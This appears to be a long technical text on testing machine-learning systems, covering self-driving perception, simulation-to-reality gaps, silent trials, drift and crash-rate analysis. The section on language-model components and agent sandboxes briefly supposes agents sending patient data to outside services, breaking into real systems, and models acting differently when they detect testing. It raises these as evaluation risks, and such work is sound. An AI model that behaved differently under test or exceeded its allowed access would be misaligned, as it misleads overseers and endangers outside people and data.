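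In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 test images and let the search run for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. Neural Coverage led to more errors, and a higher share of errors among the generated images, than random transformation or any other measure they tried. If anything, the random search had an advantage, because it could distort images without limit, which should have made errors easier to cause. Boundary, strong activation and *k*-multisection coverage were among the least effective measures.

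There is also evidence against guiding a search by coverage. Yang and colleagues report that when Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to a gradient-based search, the search became worse at causing errors. According to Kim and colleagues, the same work found that raising neuron coverage can lead to less natural images. An unnatural image is of little use for testing the stop-sign detector unless the camera could plausibly record something like it.

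A team with access to gradients should therefore probably begin with a gradient-based search and add a guided search over realistic transformations, since the 2022 replication suggests that the two find different failures. It should compare the guided search with random transformations under the same limits and computing time. If the guided search doesn't find more distinct failures than the random transformations, calculating coverage is wasted effort.

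### Choosing which images to label

A fleet of cars can record millions of frames, but people can draw boxes on only a small fraction of them. Ranking methods try to put the likely failures first, so that annotators spend their time on those. One of the simplest, DeepGini, uses the probabilities *p*ᵢ that a classifier assigns to the possible classes:

score = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ².

The score is 0.5 if the classifier gives two classes 50% each, and about 0.02 if it gives one class 99%. Annotators label the highest-scoring images first. Some errors will rank low, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. In object detection, a detector that misses a sign completely may produce no box for it, and therefore no probabilities to rank.

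*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) ranks images for labelling by how much the activations inside the network change when each image is altered slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it. The method adds up these changes across neurons. In a small example with two neurons, four images have total changes of 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.15, so annotators would label the third image first and the second one last. To save time, the method uses only the 10% of neurons that react most.

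With a small digit classifier, 81.8% of the top 5% of images that this method selected were failures. Huang and colleagues report that this is 20% higher than earlier methods achieved. The images were transformed versions of the standard ones, so the figure does not measure how well the method would work on real camera frames.

A figure like 81.8% describes only the selected inputs and doesn't estimate the classifier's overall failure rate. Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled frames and the classifier misses a sign in 400 of them, a true failure rate of 4%. A good ranking might place 300 of the 400 failures among its top 500 frames. Labelling only those 500 gives a failure rate of 60%. No later calculation can correct this, because the other 9,500 frames had no chance of selection and, as far as the team knows, could contain no failures or thousands.

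The remedy is to label a random sample of the remaining frames as well. If the team labels 500 of the 9,500 and finds five failures, each labelled frame stands for 19, which suggests 95 failures in the remainder. The estimate for the whole pool is then

(300 + 5 × 19) / 10,000 = 3.95%.

More generally, the team counts each failure as 1, divides it by the probability that its frame would be selected, adds up the results and divides the total by the size of the pool. This requires every frame to have a known selection probability greater than zero.

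Ranking used this way can make the estimate more precise. The standard error in this example is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for 1,000 frames chosen at random. But the random sample from the remainder must be large enough. If it had only 50 frames, each failure found would represent 190, and there is a 59% chance that the sample would contain no failures. The team would then estimate a failure rate of 3% and could easily accept that figure.

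The highest-ranked frames may also be very similar to one another. If 200 of the top 500 show the same faded sign, the annotators label 200 frames to find one problem. Limiting the number of frames per sign, or choosing a diverse subset of the highest-ranked frames, would let them find more problems with the same amount of labelling, as long as the team records how the choice changed each frame's probability of selection.

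## Tests of the whole system in simulation and on trial

Correcting every failure found in labelled frames does not show whether the car will stop at a stop sign, because stopping also depends on the decision component, the brakes, the delays between them, and what the camera records once the car has begun to react. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that researchers have published much less on testing integrated systems than on testing the learned component alone.

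### Component errors and system failures

Two components that each work correctly can fail together if their assumptions differ. Suppose the detector reports the distance from the camera to the sign, but the decision component treats it as the distance from the front bumper. If the camera sits two metres behind the bumper, the car stops two metres past the intended point even though every detection was right. An unexpected half-second delay between components can also make the car stop too late, adding about seven metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h.

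Feedback is a less obvious cause. In offline testing, a network processes recorded images, and its outputs do not affect the next image. In online testing, the network controls a real or simulated car, so each error affects the images that follow. A car whose heading is wrong by one degree drifts about a metre sideways in four seconds at 50 km/h. The network then has to steer from a position that may be rare in its training data.

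Haq, Shin and colleagues tested steering networks both offline and online in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Wherever the results disagreed, the offline result was more optimistic, because small errors accumulated in the online test until the car left its lane. Their follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), found that offline tests missed many safety violations that online tests exposed. They could not identify any situations in which offline testing was accurate enough to replace online testing.

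An error in one component does no harm if another part of the system compensates for it. A car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds and records about 173 frames. A detector that misses the sign in twelve of these frames, scattered over the approach, falls short of its 95% requirement. But a decision component that needs only three detections in any five frames would probably still brake the car in time.

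In the study by Haq and colleagues, by contrast, large offline errors always led to severe violations, probably because the steering network controlled the car directly and no later stage could discard a bad output. Still, offline error does not reliably predict driving quality. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) cites earlier work in which two networks with similar prediction errors drove very differently.

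### From simulation to supervised trial

Teams usually start with a simulated system and replace its parts with real ones in stages:

| Stage | What is real | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The driving software | Feedback, and dangerous situations that testers can repeat thousands of times |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the on-board computer, and sometimes the sensors | Real delays, and faults in the converted model or its processor |
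| Closed-course trial | The whole car, with dummies in place of people | Real light, sensor noise, brakes and tyres |
| Supervised trial | The whole car in its intended setting, with a person ready to take over | Situations that nobody planned |

Other tests combine simulation with a real car. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the car drives through an empty space while its software receives simulated images. Mixed reality adds virtual objects, such as a pedestrian, to the images from the car's own camera.

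Later stages are more realistic but allow far fewer runs. Showing that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). A supervised trial is therefore better at exposing wrong assumptions in the earlier tests than at measuring very rare failures. Supervision also hides some outcomes. If the safety driver brakes, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can replay the event in a simulator, but the reliability of the answer depends on the simulator's accuracy.

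Physical tests need to be repeated too. *HIFuzz* (2023), which describes staged tests of drone control software, mentions a fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator. At that rate, a single test flight would have missed the fault 86% of the time, and the team would have needed 20 take-offs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Drawing scenarios from the operational design domain

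An ODD lists conditions such as rain and darkness, but a system test also needs events that unfold over time. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) distinguishes functional, abstract, logical and concrete scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian crosses while the car turns right". An abstract scenario expresses that description as rules a computer can process. A logical scenario gives a range for each speed, distance and time, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each.

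In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues wrote a scenario of this kind for a real self-driving car at a test site in California. As the car turns right, a pedestrian begins to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three values vary: when the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds into the run), how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. A program draws the values, runs the simulation and calculates a safety score. If the rule were "always stay at least two metres from the pedestrian", the score would be the shortest distance during the run minus two metres. A shortest distance of 3.5 metres would score 1.5, and one of 1.2 metres would score −0.8, which is a violation.

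A numerical score lets a program search for dangerous cases. The program can lengthen the hesitation by half a second, keep the change if the score falls, and continue from there, whereas a plain "pass" doesn't show where to look next. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) tested models that describe a car's interior from images. In these tests, optimisation found failures much more effectively than random exploration, particularly under strict criteria for a correct answer.

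Detailed simulations are slow, so some methods first screen candidate tests with a faster approximation. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, estimated drone flight paths with a simplified simulator that ran about ten times as fast as the full one. They then used the full simulator to check the obstacle layouts that appeared dangerous. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) screens layouts with a neural network trained to predict how close the drone will come to an obstacle.

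Checking the dangerous candidates in the detailed simulator removes false alarms, but layouts that the quick method wrongly rates as safe are never checked. *SimFusion* (2026) suggests that this is a serious risk. Its two simulators, one more detailed than the other, agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios that passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so when one reported a failure, the other usually did not. A team that screens scenarios should therefore also run the detailed simulator on a random sample of those rated safe.

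### Which results carried over to the physical world

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, creating false confidence, or produce failures that do not, raising false alarms. Fremont and colleagues checked for both by repeating selected scenarios on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe cases (5 of 8) and 15 safe ones (14 of 15). If so, the true share of unsafe cases that carry over could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

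Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella ran many more tests, using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and a digital copy of both. They tested three designs of steering network, each of which had first driven 50 laps without leaving the track in either setting. They then altered the camera images during driving, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths as well as adversarial patterns. In total they ran 642 one-lap tests, half of them in simulation.

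With the corrupted images, the cars failed in 197 of 285 simulated laps and 206 of 285 physical ones. The totals are close, but the physical failures were more severe. The car left the track and did not recover in 191 physical laps, compared with 152 simulated ones. The severity of the outcome matched in 165 of the 285 pairs, or 58%. Adversarial patterns instead caused more failures in simulation (32 of 36 laps) than on the physical track (22 of 36).

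The steering commands would not have revealed the difference, because in normal driving their distributions were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, even though the cars' paths differed. Some of the gap may also come from training, since Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks on simulated and physical laps.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which configurations that passed in simulation still needed a physical test. They ran each network repeatedly with random parts switched off and used the spread of its answers as a measure of uncertainty. Of 86 configurations that passed in simulation, 25 failed physically. Testing only the more uncertain ones would have saved 44 physical tests and about 13 hours, but would have missed four of the 25 failures. They describe the missed failures as a loss of 5% because they divide by all 86 configurations,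 but four is 16% of the failures. In all four, the car left the track and did not return.

To find out which part of a simulation causes the errors, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the parts one at a time. Their small car ran either a network that steered directly from camera images or a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and a conventional algorithm. The table shows how many runs failed:

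| System and course | Physical | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
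| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

For the same network, simulation predicted failures on the hard course that did not occur in physical tests, and missed failures that did occur in the unfamiliar room. Using a real vehicle nearly eliminated the errors in its motion, but the network still failed every run on the hard course because it had learned from real images and was receiving simulated ones. Mixed reality kept the real background and matched the physical failure counts throughout, but it saves less money because it requires a physical car and course.

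The modular system's failures also came from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight physical runs on the hard course succeeded.

The samples are small. If the true failure rates were equal, a split of five failures to none would occur less than 1% of the time, but four in eight against none would occur about 8% of the time and three to none 10%. Both studies also used small cars at low speed, so their percentages do not estimate the failure rate of a full-sized vehicle.

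Researchers have also taken drones from simulation to the field. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, used a simulator to search for faults in conventional drone control software, then checked the outcomes with physical drones. The search exposed several points of failure that the developers had missed. In one simulated fault, switching to a different flight mode within a second of take-off always caused a failure, while waiting at least five seconds never did. *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a drone with a learned component, trained in a simulator that represented trees as simple geometric shapes. The drone completed 20 of 25 flights through a real forest. The skill clearly transferred, but an overall success rate is weak evidence that simulation can predict which flights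 will fail.

### Validating the simulator

Validating a simulator means comparing it with physical measurements for a particular use. The comparison can cover the sensor data, the vehicle's motion, the system's behaviour or the pass-or-fail verdict. Similar images do not guarantee the same verdict, and near a braking threshold a small timing error can change it. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 107 measured sensor data or perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

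Artificial weather also has to be checked against real weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that the setting on a rain machine is not enough to establish that its rain is realistic, and that testers also have to compare the intensity, the size and speed of the drops, and their distribution in space with those of real rain. The paper describes an earlier comparison of simulated and real driving that relied on correlations between signals such as steering angle and sideways acceleration. Correlation alone can mislead, because it would be perfect even if the simulated car always braked half as hard as the real one.

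Overall agreement between simulated and real results can also mislead. To check simulated tests of in-car models, researchers recreated simulated scenes in a real vehicle, producing 53 pairs of images. For 89% of the features compared, a model was either right on both images or wrong on both. But a model that is right 90% of the time in each setting would reach 82% even if its errors in the two were unrelated.

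A team should run the same software through matched simulated and physical scenarios, including some close to the limit between pass and fail, and repeat each one. It should report separately the share of simulated passes that fail physically and the share of simulated failures that pass physically. In the experiment by Stocco and colleagues, 25 of 86 simulated passes (29%) failed physically. Such a result would rule out accepting a car on simulation alone, though the simulator would still be useful for finding faults.

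The scenarios used to validate a simulator must differ from those used to tune it, and the result covers only similar conditions. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues report that United Nations guidelines on automated driving recommend justifying any extension beyond the validated scenarios. They also note that Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests, so a pass there would not support a claim about the stop-sign detector in fog. After retraining the detector or updating the simulator, developers must check which comparisons still apply.

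### Components built on language models

Users can type anything into a language model that answers questions inside another program, and earlier messages and retrieved documents also form part of its input. These inputs can't all be listed like the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign table, so no test set can be complete for all of them, and a team that claims completeness has to state which tasks it covered. For example, an assistant might explain 40 settings of a hospital program to three kinds of user. The team can test all 120 combinations of setting and user and claim to have covered those tasks, but it can't claim to have covered every wording of every question.

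Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from a declared scope of this kind. The example is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, and each of six risks has its own tests:

| Risk | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts | Questions with answers that experts have prepared |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant must refuse or redirect, such as one for a diagnosis |
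| Loss of privacy or security | Invented names and record numbers, planted in documents, that must not appear in answers |
| Bias | Pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's age |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, repeated for each new model, prompt template or major document update |
| Misuse | Attempts to make the assistant break its rules |

Testers add successful attacks to the fixed set. Zhou also assigns the tests to three layers: the filters, the software that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application. This helps to locate a fault. If the program retrieved an outdated manual, for example, replacing the language model would not correct the answer.

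The oracle, which decides whether an answer passes the test, remains a weak point. Zhou suggests automatic checks for phrases typical of a refusal, but an answer can begin "I cannot give medical advice" and then recommend a dose, so people need to read at least a sample of the answers. The clinical example is only an illustration, and teams still need to measure how many real failures these tests catch.

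Zhou recommends shadow runs before release for high-risk uses. The assistant receives real questions, but the team only records its answers while staff work as before. This reveals questions that nobody anticipated. But like offline tests of a steering network, shadow runs leave out feedback, because nobody acts on a wrong answer or asks a follow-up question because of it.

Feedback matters even more for agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the agent could not undo, a 50-step task would fail about 40% of the time. Testers also have to examine the steps. If an agent asked to remove duplicate patient records sent them to an outside service for comparison, it could still produce a perfect final table and pass a test that examined only the table.

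In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue for testing whole sequences of an agent's actions in context. An agent may act differently from the same starting point, so testers need to repeat runs and define how much variation is acceptable. Mirto and colleagues propose writing specifications that limit what an agent may do on its own and searching for sequences of actions that lead to harm. These proposals are a research agenda and have not been tested. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 105 mainly concerned behaviour and only 14 concerned whether a system remains valid over time. These counts reflect how much researchers have studied each topic and do not measure the quality of the evidence.

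### Checking the test environment

Agent tests usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated accounts, files and websites. If the isolation fails, the test can harm people outside it. For example, if a configuration error connects the sandbox to the internet during a cybersecurity test, an agent that has been told its environment is simulated might break into a real company's system while following its instructions.

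The faulty environment would be unacceptable even if a more careful agent might notice that the system was real and stop. Before each series of tests, engineers should try to reach outside addresses from within the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails. They should also monitor the sandbox's traffic from outside, supply only passwords that work nowhere else, and have the run stop automatically if an unexpected connection appears. They should repeat the check whenever a network setting changes, just as they should compare the trained and inference models again when the converter changes.

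A test environment can also be isolated but too obviously artificial. Models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, so good results might not predict their behaviour in use.

Testers can compare a model's results on obviously artificial tasks with its results on tasks copied from real work, including the untidy files and long message histories. If the two sets are equally difficult, a higher failure rate on the realistic tasks would suggest that the artificial ones overstate the model's reliability. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the artificial tasks are adequate, because the model might recognise both sets as tests. Greater realism also makes it harder for testers to notice when a supposedly simulated website is real, so the most realistic tests need the strictest isolation checks.

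## Observation of systems in use

Real use includes situations that the designers of a test environment left out. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) recalls a driverless car operated by Cruise that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit and thrown into its path. A team could easily omit that sequence from its list of test scenarios.

Conditions also change after release. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* mentions sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and cars designed for American roads but imported into Britain. When Penda, a Kenyan healthcare provider, gave half its clinicians an assistant based on a language model, many of them received its advice late because their systems were slow. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), testing before deployment had not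 revealed this.

### Running a component silently

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the component receives live inputs in the place where it will work, but nobody acts on its outputs. *STEP* (2026), which describes a tool for such trials in pathology, adds that the model stays frozen throughout. A manufacturer could put the stop-sign detector in cars that people drive and record its detections without letting it brake. An annotator could then check the video for missed signs wherever the driver stopped but the detector reported none. This gives the team an oracle that takes little effort but is incomplete, because the comparison doesn't reveal signs that both the driver and the detector overlook.

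*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that did well in an earlier test but no better than guessing on live data. The model examines ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. The study measured its performance by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

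Kwong and colleagues suspected a change in the patients. The infants in the trial were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42% instead of 36%). But giving the model each infant's age and the affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.85. The original test could not have exposed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

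The 0.85 was no longer an independent result, since the team had used the same kidneys to find the fault. The team therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, in which the model scored 0.91. At the chosen threshold, it caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but flagged 46% of the others. Only 75 of the 711 were obstructed, so about four in five flagged kidneys were false alarms. The 75 came from 28 patients, which makes the 97% less certain than if each kidney had come from a different patient.

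A silent trial can also confirm an earlier test. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed the 100 people it ranked most likely to become homeless within a year. Based on earlier tests, about 20 of them were expected to become homeless, and 22 later used homelessness services. However, the existing system was still allocating rental assistance, and 12 of the 100 received it. If this kept some of them in their homes, the model's predictions were better than the count of 22 indicates.

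Silent running can also reveal faulty selection of the test data. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for running models inside medical record systems, warns of test sets that leave out patients for reasons known only later. For example, a hospital might test a model on past patients after removing everyone whose diagnosis remained uncertain. A live model must handle such patients too, because nobody can tell on arrival whose diagnosis will remain uncertain.

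The quality of silent trials varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them among 891 articles. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians established on site. A silent trial also cannot show whether a system helps anyone, because nobody receives its advice. Showing that requires comparing people who receive the advice with people who do not. Penda did this by giving the advice to half of its clinicians and running its assistant silently for the other half, which showed when it would have alerted them. Such evidence is rare. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

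### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data after release. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night. In a concept shift, the right answers for the same inputs change. If surgeons began to operate on fewer infants, for example, "surgery" would no longer be the right label for some kidney images. A monitor that compares only inputs cannot detect a concept shift, so the team also needs some recent labels.

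To detect covariate shift, the monitor compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the training frames and 75% of this week's frames are darker than some brightness level, the distance is at least 0.15. As with the chi-squared test, differences too small to matter will be statistically significant when a fleet records millions of frames, so the team should set a limit on the distance itself.

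A control chart follows one figure over time and raises an alarm when it lies more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, a stable figure causes a false alarm on 0.27% of days. A team that tracks 50 such figures can therefore expect about one false alarm a week.

The choice of baseline matters most for ageing sensors. Suppose a scratched lens loses 1% of its remaining contrast each week. A monitor that compares each week with the one before never measures more than that 1% change, yet after a year the lens has lost about 41% of its contrast. Comparison with a fixed baseline from the training data would reveal the loss. The monitor also needs a short window to detect sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, because a weekly average would show them too late.

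A drift alarm means that the inputs have changed, which may or may not affect performance. To find out, the team can label a random sample of recent frames and compare the error rate with the requirement.

### Scores and thresholds for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for individual inputs that are unlike the training data. The detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. One of the simplest scores is 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability. An image that the classifier labels a stop sign with probability 0.97 scores 0.03, and one with a highest probability of 0.55 scores 0.45. However, this score can miss unfamiliar inputs, because networks often assign high class probabilities to inputs unlike any in their training data.

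Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Let *z* be the list of features that a network computes from the image, μ the mean of those features over the training images and Σ their covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance is

*D* = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)).

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the training images, an image with a value of 18 scores 4.

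To set the threshold, the team scores familiar images that it did not use for training. If it accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, it chooses the score that 5% of these images exceed. It then measures the share of a set of unfamiliar images that exceeds the same score. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms.

Even a detector with good results in such a test can be impractical if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of them, wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and 99,900 are familiar, so the detector raises

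0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones.

That is about 53 false alarms for each true one. At thirty frames a second, a camera would produce about one and a half false alarms every second. To get one false alarm per true one while still catching 95%, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than one might hope, because consecutive frames are not independent.

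The 95% is uncertain because it depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. An unfamiliar sign with the same shape and colours as a known one is much harder to tell from a road scene the system knows than a photograph of a kitchen is. The 2025 review identifies detecting such similar images as an open problem. It cites an experiment in which CLIP, the model that matches images with text, detected them with over 90% accuracy when given the names of the unfamiliar classes, but a team that knew those names in advance could also have collected photographs of the classes.

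The review concludes that this kind of detection will be a vital part of a safe autonomous system but cannot establish safety by itself. It criticises studies that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may raise an alarm under a black one, although the colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. An input well inside the operational design domain (ODD) can also cause a dangerous error that the detector never flags. For safety, missing few unfamiliar inputs usually matters more than a good overall score, but too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it. Very few studies report how long detection takes, and even fewer report the worst-case time, which is essential information for a moving car.

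For the stop-sign detector, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Saving a frame for later inspection does little harm, so a sensitive threshold makes sense. Braking on a busy road could cause a collision, so that response needs a much stricter threshold or confirmation from another sensor.

### Crash records and exposure

An incident count needs a denominator, the exposure, which is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened. The best-documented example is Waymo's driverless taxi service in the United States. Teoh and colleagues, who carried out their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not operate. The rates are crashes per million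 miles:

| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, rate | Human drivers, rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Struck from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
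| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Earlier studies had found reductions of 64%, when the cars still belonged to Google's self-driving project, and 55%, over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, so the longer record confirms the earlier ones. It is still too short to assess the rarest outcomes. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 33% chance of recording none. The injury figures also make the driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because about half of the driverless cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside.

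Reporting bias could have reversed the main result. During the study period, companies had to report almost any physical contact involving an automated car, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The cleaned data contain 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars on public roads. Counting all of them over 50 million miles gives 7.4 incidents per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each incident and kept the 64 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

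Such judgements are subjective, although the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected about 139 incidents, or 45% of those they rejected, which seems unlikely. Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

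The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison group. Waymo's own analysis covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes. For San Francisco, it uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo multiplies the human rate by 1.47 to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The estimated reduction in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs. Both comparisons favour the driverless cars, but a safety case that quotes either percentage should specify which drivers and streets it refers to.

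Most other companies do not publish their mileage. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes of the kind people would report, but without the mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether this is a high rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but provides no rates. A type of crash can make up a larger share of the mix even when its rate is lower. Waymo's estimated rate of being struck from behind is 40% lower than human drivers', but these crashes account for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are lower by an even greater margin.

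### Software updates and the field record

A field record applies to the software versions that were in use when it was collected. Waymo's 50 million miles span several years of software changes, with about 40 million driven in 2024. Strictly speaking, each update resets the count of failure-free use, just as retraining resets the count of passed tests. The old record still has some value as prior evidence if the change is small and the team can show what it affects.

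A bad update may also take too long to detect from field data. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of reportable crashes from 1.28 to 2.56 per million miles. Over 7.8 million miles, the old version would have about 10 crashes and the new one about 20. If the company raised an alarm at 16 crashes, it would have an 84% chance of catching the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Driving that far would take about ten weeks at Waymo's 2024 mileage, and a company with monthly updates would have replaced the version twice by then.

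Minor incidents provide an earlier warning because they are more frequent. With 7.4 incidents of any severity per million miles, the same test would take less than two weeks. But it would catch only updates that also make minor incidents more common, and the company has to keep its definition of an incident fixed. In June 2025, the US regulator raised the threshold for reporting damage, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean that driving has improved.

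Teams also need field data to confirm that a repair worked. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that in some cases a software fix did not end the problem. A team should therefore turn each field failure into a permanent test and keep counting similar failures after the update.

### From a field finding to new tests

When a system fails in the field, the team should find the cause before collecting more data. Kwong and colleagues could have spent months gathering images of younger infants without correcting the file format. If the stop-sign detector starts missing signs, the team can first run the saved frames through the original trained model. If that model finds the signs, the likely cause is the conversion or the car's processor. If it misses them too, the team can check whether the camera has aged, whether the data lack examples of the condition,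 or whether the condition is missing from the ODD.

The stop-sign table doesn't include snow, for example. If cars encounter snow in use, the team has to add it to the ODD or stop the system from operating in it. Adding snow at three levels would triple the number of combinations from 1,728 to 5,184. The data requirements would also change, and then the collection, audit and training. The 2025 review also calls for returning to the specification after a lasting shift, and for updating the unfamiliar-input detector and the safety case along with the model.

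How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Inputs have drifted, same model | Error rate on a random sample of recent inputs; a full campaign if it no longer meets the requirement |
| New alarm threshold | Replay of recorded inputs, counting missed and false alarms, and a system test of the response |
| New camera or image format | Verification on images from the new source, a new baseline for the monitors, and a silent trial |
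| Retrained model | All verification and robustness tests, comparison with the converted model, and system tests |
| New city or newly listed condition | Data audit, new verification data, all tests of the retrained model, and trials in the new setting |

Once developers have used field failures for retraining, those failures belong in the development data or among the permanent tests, so the team needs fresh data for verification, as in the second kidney trial.

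Components built on language models need retesting even if their owner changes nothing, because the model's provider can release a new version. Where a full trial is impractical, Zhou recommends a limited release with close monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. For the clinical research assistant, the team might withdraw a new version after the first confirmed leak of a patient's details, or once wrong answers exceed an agreed share of a daily random sample.

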